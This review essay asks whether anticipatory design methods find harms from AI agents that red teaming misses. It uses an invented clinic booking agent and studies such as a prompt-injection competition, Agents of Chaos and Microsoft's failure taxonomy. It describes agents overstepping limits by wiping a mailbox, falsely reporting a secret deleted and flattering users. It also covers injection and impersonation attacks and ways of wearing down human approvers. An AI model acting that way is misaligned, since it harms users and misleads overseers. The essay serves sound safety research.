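# Can anticipatory design methods surface AI agent harms that red teaming misses?

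## AI agents, deployment harms and the ways of looking for them

Red teaming means probing a working AI system as an adversary would, to make it fail or cause harm. The anticipatory methods covered here are speculative design, anticipatory technology ethics, value sensitive design and pre-mortems, which have people reason about the harms a system could cause in use, often before anyone has built it. People who must divide a limited budget between the two approaches have reason to care whether anticipatory methods find harms that red teaming misses. The spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, has made the choice more pressing.

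### What an AI agent is

The term has no settled definition. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), an article from CNIL, the French data protection authority, a February 2026 report by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, lists around ten competing proposals. The OECD's summary of that report, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. It reserves "agentic AI" for larger systems in which several coordinated agents divide up a task and work on it for long periods. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same core definition but treats autonomy as a matter of degree, based on how much work a system completes between points of human involvement. A similar working definition is enough for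 comparing ways to find harm: an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or files toward a goal a user has set, with some steps unsupervised.

A chatbot produces text and a person usually decides what to do with it, whereas an agent acts on its own output. It uses a user's credentials, so it acts with the user's authority in the calendar, the payment system or the file store. It works in several steps, so an early wrong guess can affect every later step, and it does much of this while nobody is watching. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 records of publicly disclosed events, therefore treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority.

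Wang and colleagues similarly concluded from 695 documented incidents that what a person could know, see, stop or undo depended heavily on how the agent was configured, not only on the model. The same model might draft a message for approval in one office and send it without review in another. They add that the person harmed is often not the person who delegated the task, that actions are harder to take back than statements, and that part of the responsibility moves to whoever configured the deployment. In one case, an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore that person's place.

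The contrast with chatbots has limits, though. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into twelve modes and found all twelve at both low and high autonomy. They caution that this result partly reflects their collection, which consists mostly of low-autonomy incidents, and that they could study only publicly reported incidents. Their evidence supports the view that harms change form and spread further as people delegate more, but not that a wholly new set of harms appears.

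### Attacking and imagining

Deployment harm is harm to users, bystanders or institutions that arises from a system's use in the world. It is realized harm if a real party has suffered it. Kumar and colleagues distinguish realized harm from demonstrated failure. For example, a researcher who shows that a crafted email could make an office assistant leak files has demonstrated a failure, but no customer has yet been harmed. Deployment harm can also come from a no-adversary failure, in which an agent causes harm although nobody attacked it or gave it malicious input.

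Red teaming came to AI from military war-gaming by way of cybersecurity. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that this origin led red teamers to see harm as something hostile actors impose and to give less attention to structural harms, such as a model's poorer treatment of some dialects. They interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets for language models. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are a better guide to academic work on models than to company teams attacking agents.

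An agent gives such teams more to attack than a chatbot does. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or web page. Teams commonly report an attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that a judge scores as producing the targeted harmful behaviour. Coverage, a different measure, is the share and kinds of possible harms that a method can reach. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), who organized large public exercises, describe a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface" as the main objective of red teaming. A high attack success rate is not evidence of such a view, because a team can break an agent on nine attempts out of ten with every attempt aimed at the same kind of harm.

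Some writers define "red teaming" more broadly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that red teams work during design, questioning the proposed architecture and asking how people might come to rely too much on the system. Under that definition, much of what anticipatory methods do is already red teaming, and comparing the two no longer makes sense. But *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming in organizations, notes that the practice has not yet become part of early design and development. The narrower definition, which requires a working system and an adversary's stance, fits what most teams do.

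The anticipatory methods do not need a working system. Speculative design creates stories, objects or scenes from an imagined future. A design fiction is a story or mock object of this kind, made so that people can react to a technology in use. Anticipatory technology ethics reasons from the features of a technology still in development to the products and uses that may follow and the moral problems these would raise. Value sensitive design starts with the people a system will affect and what they care about, and uses those values to guide technical decisions. It pays particular attention to indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system but do not use it. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down the reasons.

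All four methods can serve as harm elicitation, which is any structured exercise in which organizers ask people to name harms a system could cause. (Red teamers often use "elicit" to mean provoking a harmful output from a model.) Wang and colleagues raise an early doubt about similar methods, such as ethics checklists and consequence scanning. They write that these give a team a precautionary process but no documented failures to reason from.

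### A clinic booking agent

An invented case makes the methods easier to compare, though it is not evidence for any of them. A medical clinic installs an agent to run its appointments. The practice manager gives it the single goal of keeping the calendar full and reducing missed appointments.

The agent is allowed to read and reply to every message in the booking inbox, and to create, move and delete calendar entries. It may also charge $40 to the card on file when the calendar shows that a patient missed an appointment without cancelling 24 hours ahead. It cannot open medical records, but patients often describe their symptoms in their messages. It works through the reception desk's shared account, so the calendar logs each change under reception's name. Nobody approves individual actions, but the receptionists get a summary at the end of the day.

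| Party | Relation to the agent | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Practice manager | User: sets the goal and the fee rule | Income, patients' trust, legal standing |
| Receptionists | Users: hand over the inbox and read the daily summary | Their good name, if others blame them for logged changes |
| Patients who email the clinic | Users: book, move and cancel appointments | Care, money, private details |
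| Patients who only telephone | Indirect stakeholders | Slots that the agent has already filled by email |
| Relatives who pay or drive | Indirect stakeholders | Fees on their cards, time off work |
| Doctors and nurses | Indirect stakeholders: work to the calendar the agent edits | Rest, and enough time for each patient |

Some of the patients in the third row will not know that software is answering them. They are still users, because they ask the agent to do things and it does them.

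When a patient writes to cancel an appointment, the agent matches the sender to a name, deletes the appointment, offers the slot to someone on the waiting list and confirms the change to both. If it matches the wrong name, another patient loses their appointment and the sender still has the one they tried to cancel, before a receptionist reads the summary.

### Three ways to miss a harm

Suppose a red team tests this agent for two weeks and does not report a harm that patients later suffer. "The red team missed it" may mean any of three things.

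The harm may have been *beyond reach*. Over a year, patients who have paid the fee might stop booking altogether, and those who only telephone might find the good slots taken. Such a harm arises from what hundreds of people do over months, so no message to the agent will produce it in a test. Testers could establish some of the causes, for instance that the agent fills slots by email first, but they could not observe the result.

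Red teaming can also miss a harm that testers could have found because their instructions didn't ask for it. Suppose a patient cancels an appointment from a new email address. The agent fails to match the sender, leaves the appointment in place and charges $40 the next day. Anyone who sent such a message would see the failure, but the organizers had told the team to extract private data. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, varied only the instructions in a set of automated exercises and found that the attack success rate changed with them. They conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". The instructions also depend on who writes them, and *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, treats who gets to define problematic behaviour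 as an open question.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which a testing brief left out a known risk. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had explicitly made it part of the hands-on testing. The case involves a chatbot and a kind of expert testing that OpenAI lists separately from red teaming, so it does not show how often red teams' briefs omit known risks.

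The same episode is, at least in part, a case of testers finding a harm that the organization did not act on. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because its formal evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like it. *Organization Matters* describes a slower version of this problem, in which choices fixed early in development, such as the model architecture or a narrow use case, make changes harder even after red teaming has exposed clear vulnerabilities.

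Findings can also fail to reach other developers. At a security conference in October 2024, a US government-backed exercise found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the government never published the results. Other developers therefore could not learn from the full report, though the makers of the tested systems may have fixed the flaws.

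The line between harms that red teaming cannot find and harms it was not asked to find depends on how red teaming is defined. A tester who poses as a confused patient with a new email address is hardly an adversary, so under a strict definition, red teaming could not find the wrongful fee either. A team with a broader brief would run that test. Much of the disagreement about what red teaming can find is about how broad the brief can be before the work should be called something else.

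What anticipatory methods could add depends on why red teaming missed a harm. If red teaming cannot reach the harm, they might offer something that further attacks could not. If nobody asked the red team to look for it, a better brief may be enough. A workshop with receptionists and patients could help to write that brief, but so could an afternoon spent reviewing a list of past incidents, so the workshop would have to produce a better brief to justify the extra effort.

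Imagining more harms does little about the ones that testers found and the organization ignored. Anticipatory methods might still help because they can start early, and *Organization Matters* suggests that critics get a better hearing while a system is still changing. But the study suggests this about earlier red teaming, so it supports starting early rather than any particular method. Imagined harms may also be easier to dismiss, since at OpenAI favourable numbers outweighed even the unease of testers who had used the finished model.

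Advocates of anticipatory design and advocates of red teaming disagree on four points. The first is whether structured exercises help people name a wider range of harms or mostly collect those the participants would have listed anyway. The second is whether the harms agents have caused so far required an attacker. If many did not, that would be a reason not to rely on simulated attacks alone. The third is how much weight to give an imagined harm. A red team can provide a log of the agent misbehaving, while a workshop can provide only a plausible scenario, and it is unclear what would make that scenario count as a finding. The fourth, still unresolved, is whether engineers can turn such a scenario into a test that the running agent could pass or fail.

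## The case for attacking the running agent

When a red team makes an agent leak a file, it has a log of the input, the agent's actions and the result. Engineers can replay the input, change the system and replay it again. Practitioners value this above all because everyone on the project can inspect the failure instead of arguing about whether the harm is plausible. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about a web browser with a built-in agent, recommends that developers "continuously pressure-test real systems, react to failures, and ship concrete fixes".

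Practitioners also argue that a running agent does things nobody imagined. Its behaviour depends on the model, the tools, the stored memory and whoever sends it messages, and nobody can work through all the combinations beforehand. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in a live laboratory setting, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues add that one counterexample is enough to show that an agent is vulnerable, whereas showing that it is robust takes extensive evidence.

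### From threat model to retest

The team first writes a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they know and what they can touch. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with an unusually explicit threat model. Each attacker controlled one fixed part of one outside source, such as the body of an email. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on an agent's weakness to a single planted message. They did not study attackers who adapt over several turns.

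The team then chooses a target and decides what permissions it will have. The target may be the product itself, a copy filled with invented data, or a real model in a staged environment. The competition used staged environments, with 18 scenarios for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen. Each scenario paired an ordinary task with a closely related harmful action. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of the summary.

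People or software can make the attempts. Kennedy and colleagues opened one exercise to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people, who tried, among other things, to make a meal planner give harmful food advice. OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacker drafts a malicious message and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker then revises the message and repeats the test several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had appeared neither in the company's human red teaming nor in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

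To judge whether an attack worked, most of the competition's scenarios used a program to check whether the agent had taken the targeted action and a second judge to score the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 against written criteria. An attack had to pass both checks to succeed. The criteria always included concealment, because users tend to read only the final reply and will accept a harmful result if nothing in the reply looks odd. The organizers based the pass mark of seven on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a still larger contest in 2025, in which AI judges ruled first and government experts heard appeals.

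The attack success rate depends on what the team counts as an attempt. Participants in the 2026 competition held 271,588 chats with the agents, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded in 8,648. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by chats and report a rate of 3.2%, but dividing by submissions gives 12.8%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain when two such rates are comparable. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on three choices:

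- the criteria for what counts as a success
- the mix of harmful goals from which the attempts come
- the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker knows and can spend

Two systems' attack success rates can show that one is safer only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the test measures both accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless use of these rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. The number of tries similarly affects the comparison. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that, with attacks selected from its contest, a single try broke the agents' rules on 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, while ten tries brought most models close to 100%.

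Developers can use the attacks they find to fix an agent and test later versions. OpenAI retrained its browser agent on the attacks it had found, strengthened the safeguards around the model, and released the update to all users. Its post doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers cannot tell how much it helped. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks and found that 45% worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

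They also found that an attack did not always work a second time on the model it had originally broken, though at least half did for the Claude and GPT models. So if an engineer replays an attack once and it fails, the flaw may still be there. More attack data does not guarantee a better fix either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger set of attacks may just be one attack repeated many times.

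### What 272,000 attempts found

In the 2026 competition, 464 participants used this procedure to attack 13 models and succeeded against every one. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools, like the clinic's (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

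Newer models have replaced these, and Anthropic describes one of them, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Even a low attack success rate matters, though, when an agent reads thousands of outside messages a day. Successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly constant pace throughout the contest, so participants had not run out of ways to break even the strongest models.

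The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took part in the analysis, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such contests improve on fixed tests because human attackers adapt to each defence, as real adversaries do. The results also suggest that a developer can learn more from a few successful attacks on a model that is hard to break than from hundreds on one that is easy to break. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

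The total of 8,648 successes is a poor measure of coverage because it overstates the variety of what participants found. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one person worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which supports Zorz's warning. The organizers had written every harmful action in advance, so participants discovered new ways to cause those harms but had no reason in the contest to look for other harms. The format is still growing. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the October 2026 relaunch, aimed at agents, carries $300,000 in prizes.

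### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues ran a much looser exercise in February 2026. They built six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. Each agent had an owner and its own virtual machine, and used email and the chat service Discord. Two of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them in any way they liked.

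The study reports eleven cases. In one, two agents successfully taught each other to download research papers. The other ten contain failures, which the table sorts by whether they needed hostile intent. In four of the ten, only part of the case needed it.

| Case | What happened without hostile intent | What took hostile intent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A stranger's secret | An agent wiped its owner's local email setup to protect the secret | |
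| 2. Requests from non-owners | Agents ran file commands for almost anyone who asked | A researcher invented a deadline and obtained 124 email records |
| 3. Private data | | An agent refused to give a Social Security number, then disclosed the emails containing it |
| 4. Endless activity | An agent answered a monitoring request with two scripts that never stop | A researcher set two agents replying to each other for about an hour |
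| 5. Storage | An agent asked to remember conversations kept an ever-growing file | Repeated large attachments disabled the email server |
| 6. Provider's limits | The model provider's service cut off answers on politically sensitive topics | |
| 7. Public naming | An agent named six researchers in a public post without their consent | One of them used the breach to extract ever larger concessions |
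| 8. Impersonation | | A researcher posing as the owner had an agent delete its own files |
| 10. Planted rules | | An agent followed a document that a researcher kept editing, and removed people from a chat server |
| 11. False accusation | | An agent sent a defamatory message to its email contacts |

The left-hand column lists cases where an ordinary person could innocently have made the same request, although the researchers were testing the agents throughout. The researcher who asked for file monitoring worded the request to try to start a loop. In the first case, the researcher pressed an agent to delete a private message, as someone who regretted sending one might well do.

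That case is also the clearest example of a failure nobody had imagined. The researchers were testing whether the agent would reveal a secret to its owner. It disclosed that a secret existed but not what it was, and the researcher then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the account and, once the researcher agreed, destroyed its own access to the mailbox. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. A team reasoning in advance might have listed "reveals a secret" as a risk, but it would have had more trouble predicting this sequence. Only someone who compared the agent's report with the mailbox could have caught the false claim.

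Other surprises came up during ordinary use. One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. In another test, an agent mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two.

The study is the best evidence that open-ended red teaming can find social harms. The public post exposed people who had not agreed to appear in it, the false accusation reached people on a mailing list, and the planted rules led an agent to exclude members from a shared space. The exercise, which its organizers call red teaming, also produced a finding about relationships between people. Shapira and colleagues trace several of the failures to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable way to work out whom they served, who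 else their actions affected and what they owed to each.

The setup probably made some failures more likely or more severe. The agents could run any command on their machines, and strangers could message them directly, contrary to OpenClaw's security advice. A more restricted agent could not have left scripts running on a server, though it could still have published somebody's name. The study was not designed to estimate failure rates and gives none. Its testers were all AI researchers who knew they were dealing with experimental agents.

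Their unsuccessful attacks show that a failed attempt proves little. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed. In one channel, an agent detected that an account with a changed display name was not its owner's. The same trick worked when a researcher opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt. If the team had stopped after the failed attempts, it might have reported that its agents could resist impersonation.

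### A year of attacks on Microsoft's list

Microsoft's AI Red Team published a list of the ways agents fail, then revised it after a year of attacking agents, so comparing the two versions gives a rough comparison between forecasting and testing. Version 1.0, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025), lists 27 failure modes. Sixteen concern security, meaning a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, and eleven concern safety, typically meaning harm to users or society.

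According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the first version of the taxonomy started from failures the team had already found in the company's own agents, and the team then refined it with colleagues and outside developers. But it also covered systems that nobody had yet built, and Microsoft later called it "largely forward-looking".

Version 2.0 followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven added categories:

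- supply chain compromise, in which a plugin or tool description from elsewhere carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect what the agent is working toward
- trust escalation between agents, in which a compromised agent claims permissions it lacks and a coordinating agent does not check
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, for example through text too small for people to read
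- session context contamination, in which material introduced early skews later steps although no single step looks wrong
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools
- disclosure of the agent's capabilities or architecture, such as the rules that decide when it asks a person for approval

Testing clearly deserves credit for some of these additions. Session context contamination is hard to notice on paper because each step looks normal. Microsoft's red teamers also found that many of their most damaging attacks depended on an agent disclosing its internal details, which is usually only a minor embarrassment with a chatbot. Other additions owe more to changes in technology. The plugin standard spread, and agents that operate a screen came into commercial use, after the first version appeared. A list of anticipated harms written a year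 later might have included both without anyone running attacks.

The engagements also showed which of the original predictions mattered most. Version 1.0 already listed ways around human approval, and red teamers exploited this weakness more consistently than any other. They wore approvers down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that did not seem to need review on their own. A forecast can identify such a weakness, but a team with 27 entries and a limited budget also needs to know which to address first. Microsoft says that the year's findings confirmed some predictions and falsified others, though it does not identify the falsified ones in its announcement.

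The seven categories added after a year of engagements all concern attacks. The list's social harms were there from the start, including unfair allocation between users, loss of knowledge within an organization, and consent that people cannot properly understand. The revision is therefore good evidence that testing extends a list of attacks, but not that it extends a list of social harms. The lack of new social harms may reflect what Microsoft's teams were looking for more than what red teaming can find, since *Agents of Chaos* found several such harms in two weeks.

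### Red teaming the clinic agent

Anyone who knows the clinic's booking address can write to its agent, so a sensible threat model would give the attacker an email account and one patient's name. A test could realistically have the attacker try to delete that patient's appointment, find out when the patient will be at the clinic, or trigger the $40 fee. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* includes an example in which a user talked an assistant into disclosing another patient's medical records.

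The red team makes a copy of the inbox and calendar, fills it with invented patients and connects it to a payment system that records charges without making them. The agent keeps its real permissions, including the shared reception account. Testers and an automated attacker send the agent messages. After each message, a program compares the calendar and the list of charges with what they should be. A second check covers the daily summary, because receptionists may be able to reverse a wrongful deletion they see there.

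Suppose 12 of 400 messages delete somebody else's appointment, a success rate of 3%. The clinic could then have the agent send a confirmation link to the phone number on file before it cancels anything. The team would replay the 12 successful messages several times each, send 400 new ones and check that real patients can still cancel. If all 400 new messages fail, the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.75%, provided the attempts are independent. That figure applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried.

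An exercise modelled on *Agents of Chaos* would add two weeks in which testers pose as patients, relatives and receptionists, with no fixed list of targets. They might find the agent repeatedly answering one worried patient's email, or reporting in the summary a cancellation that the calendar does not show. A parent who books for two children with the same surname might lose one of the appointments. The testers would see these failures happen, so nobody would need to have predicted them.

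The red-team exercise does require a working agent, and by then the clinic has decided to run it through reception's shared login. Microsoft says comparable design choices, such as how agents prove their identity to one another, cost substantially less to build in from the start than to add after deployment. The red team could show that the calendar attributes the agent's mistakes to receptionists, but the clinic would have to rebuild part of a finished system to correct this.

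## The case that red teaming finds what its instructions name

Critics of red teaming mostly accept that it gives solid evidence about the harms a team looks for, but they worry about the harms it doesn't look for. They argue that an exercise needs a definition of harm, because without one neither testers nor judges can tell a successful attack from an odd reply. Someone usually chooses that definition before testing starts, and testers then have little reason to look for harms outside it, while judges have no way to score them. If the critics are right, a report that lists few harms may reflect a narrow definition of harm as much as a safe system.

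The clinic's red team chose its targets by asking what an outsider with an email account might want. The brief did not mention patients who contact the clinic only by phone, or receptionists whose names appear beside the agent's mistakes. An agent that resisted every attack could still harm both groups.

When organizers hardly define harm, they leave the choice of harms to whoever they recruit. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Anthropic exercise that told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and then had them judge whether the replies were harmful. The exercise still relied on a definition of harm, the workers' own sense of what was bad, so it does not clearly undermine the first premise.

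### Who chooses the harms

Many testers take their definition of harm from somebody else's dataset. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, ten of whom reused existing collections of harmful prompts and the categories the original makers had chosen. They rarely questioned those categories, although one interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts because he thought the labels were wrong.

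The twelve who built their own datasets had more freedom but also had to decide what to leave out. One team collecting prompts about social stigma kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Another team fixed 22 categories of risk before testing began. A third took what users of a social chatbot had tried and sorted it into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that categories fixed in advance can miss unexpected harms, while categories drawn from observation depend more on the researcher's judgement.

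In companies, managers or the state may choose what red teamers look for. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. One tested a social media company's comment-writing bot. He and his colleagues each had a share of a keyword list, and their discussions did not go beyond it. Another helped test a government chatbot by writing prompts that might make it repeat sensitive terms. Government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion had compiled four to five thousand of these terms. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender.

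Official keyword lists of this kind may be less common elsewhere, and more than half of the interviewees had less than a year of experience. But companies in any country have a reason to test only for what a regulator will check.

Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, expect company employees to overlook some harms even without such pressure. They point to social media platforms, which at first relied on their own engineers and staff to judge content and often underestimated the harms faced by women and minorities. They add that most of the more than 50 outside experts OpenAI consulted before releasing GPT-4 in 2023 came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that polices online abuse. They argue by analogy and report no new data, and they acknowledge that outsiders have too little access to commercial red teams to know which harms those teams neglect.

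### One attacker, 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that instructions affect what red teams find. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 on software. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including how specifically they named a risk, whether they defined harm, what expertise they required and how much time they allowed. Some exercises lasted half an hour and others two weeks. Two teams could test the same system for the same class of harm with almost entirely different instructions.

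The experiment used five sets of instructions that organizations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest versions named only "physical harm", the intermediate ones named loss of life, and the most specific ones added instructions for making a particular poison.

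The same attacking model then wrote 100 prompts for each version and refined them with a standard automated method. Feffer and colleagues sent the prompts to five target models, making 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored each reply out of ten, and six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail in naming the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
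| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of the target behaviour | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more specific instructions depended on the kind of harm. They lowered the success rate for physical harm and for harm to autonomy. For psychological harm, the success rate was highest with the most specific instructions (22.7%) and lowest with the intermediate ones (16.0%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that a specific target focuses the attacker's search, which helps unless the target is too narrow or the model has strong safeguards against it. Against one model, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of the broadly worded attacks seeking physical harm succeeded, compared with only about 5% of the more specific ones.

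The results for examples and definitions are less certain. Feffer and colleagues compared original instructions that already had them with originals that did not, rather than adding or removing them. With only five originals, some other difference between the instructions could explain the results. The effect of definitions also had the weakest statistical support.

In the statistical model, the kind of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the target model. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Neither is much help in predicting whether a particular attack will work. The four features in the table account for about 6% of the variance in outcomes, and adding the target model, the kind of harm and the original instructions raises this only to about 10%. The main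 patterns reappeared when Feffer and colleagues used a leading commercial model as the attacker and then as the target.

They conclude from these results that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the wording of a brief changes how often attacks succeed within the harms it names. Every attack started from one of three named kinds of harm, and the analysis did not count harms that nobody had named. The attackers were also simulated and could only keep refining their prompts, whereas a person who notices something strange can follow it up and report it, as testers did in *Agents of Chaos*. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for studies with human testers. The experiment's targets were models answering prompts rather than agents with accounts and tools.

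A direct test of coverage would give several human teams different briefs for the same agent, then count the distinct harms each team reported, including those outside its brief. Without such a test, the claim that red teaming misses harms its instructions don't name rests mainly on the critics' reasoning. That reasoning is strong for exercises like the 2026 prompt injection competition, where the organizers wrote every harmful action in advance, and weaker for a loosely structured two-week exercise.

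### What gets left out, and why

The interviews give a better idea of which harms red teaming misses. Nineteen of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' 22 interviewees tested single prompts and single replies. That leaves out harms that build up over a conversation, including cases where each step looks harmless. The interviewees also tended to assess harm to people in general, without asking whether particular groups, such as teenagers or older adults, were at risk. None had red teamed with anyone from outside computer science, although some thought it would help.

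The reasons were mostly practical. Researchers reused a dataset that earlier papers had used because this made their results easier to compare. One interviewee preferred to improve training techniques because he thought rewriting prompts contributed little technically. Scale was another reason. One had helped run a competition with more than two million chats, far too many for people to read, so software had to do most of the judging. That kind of competition is poorly suited to finding harms that software cannot easily recognize.

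*Organization Matters* describes how pressure inside companies also limits red teaming. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and in four cases it came just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes. Managers at one company liked a red team's invented disaster reports enough to consider using them for promotion, but ordered the attacks to stop after the team broke into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. At another company, a manager hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win.

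Experts do not always fill the gaps. A company building a therapy chatbot asked psychologists for help, and they contributed standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound and the psychologists knew their patients, but they did not know how people would react to a chatbot. Users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent the questionnaires, and long ones could make some users anxious.

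Testing single prompts takes few resources, reusing old categories makes papers comparable, and testing late suits a release schedule. Attacking a system requires none of these choices, so defenders of red teaming can accept nearly all of the criticism and still say that it applies only to badly planned exercises.

### Better briefs, different people, an earlier start

The simplest remedy is to write better instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red teaming can be open-ended to explore new risks, and that the team's composition and instructions can influence which risks it covers. The critics cite these facts as a weakness, but organizers can also use them to improve an exercise. Feffer and colleagues point out that rewriting instructions costs almost nothing compared with building stronger attackers.

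Giving testers a wider brief makes it harder to tell whether this year's agent is safer than last year's. Feffer and colleagues argue that success rates from exercises with different instructions are not comparable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers already question whether red teaming gives reproducible results. A team could avoid part of this problem by running a fixed set of attacks alongside an open exercise.

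Another remedy is to change who does the testing. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that tests for stereotypes should include members of the stereotyped groups, because earlier research suggests that homogeneous teams can miss subtle stereotypes. Gillespie and colleagues see some value in this but warn that asking marginalized people to explain their marginalization can become exploitative, especially when they are unpaid. The work can also be distressing, since testers have to provoke content that harms them.

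Public exercises recruit even more widely. Kennedy and colleagues designed theirs partly because in-house teams favour categories written by developers over those that users might suggest. They chose testers for the government-backed conference exercise in October 2024 from the 30 highest scorers in the earlier national exercise for US adults. A third exercise, run with a Singapore government agency, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

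The organizers still chose much of what participants tested. In the national exercise, they asked people to make a travel adviser produce nonsensical plans and a film guide reveal spoilers. At the conference, testers worked from six risk categories based on an official US framework, but the organizers also asked them to assess how useful the framework was, which gave them some say over the categories. Kennedy and colleagues do not report how many harms participants found outside the organizers' lists, so their paper shows that public red teaming is feasible but not that it widens coverage.

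The most ambitious remedy is to start red teaming earlier and continue it throughout an AI system's life. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* divides that life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and proposes red-team questions for each. During maintenance, for example, the team would check whether anyone is watching for a gradual decline in performance and consider long-term effects such as changes in how users behave. That could reveal the clinic's slower harms, including the patients who stop booking after paying a fee. But monitoring would detect that harm only after patients had begun to suffer it.

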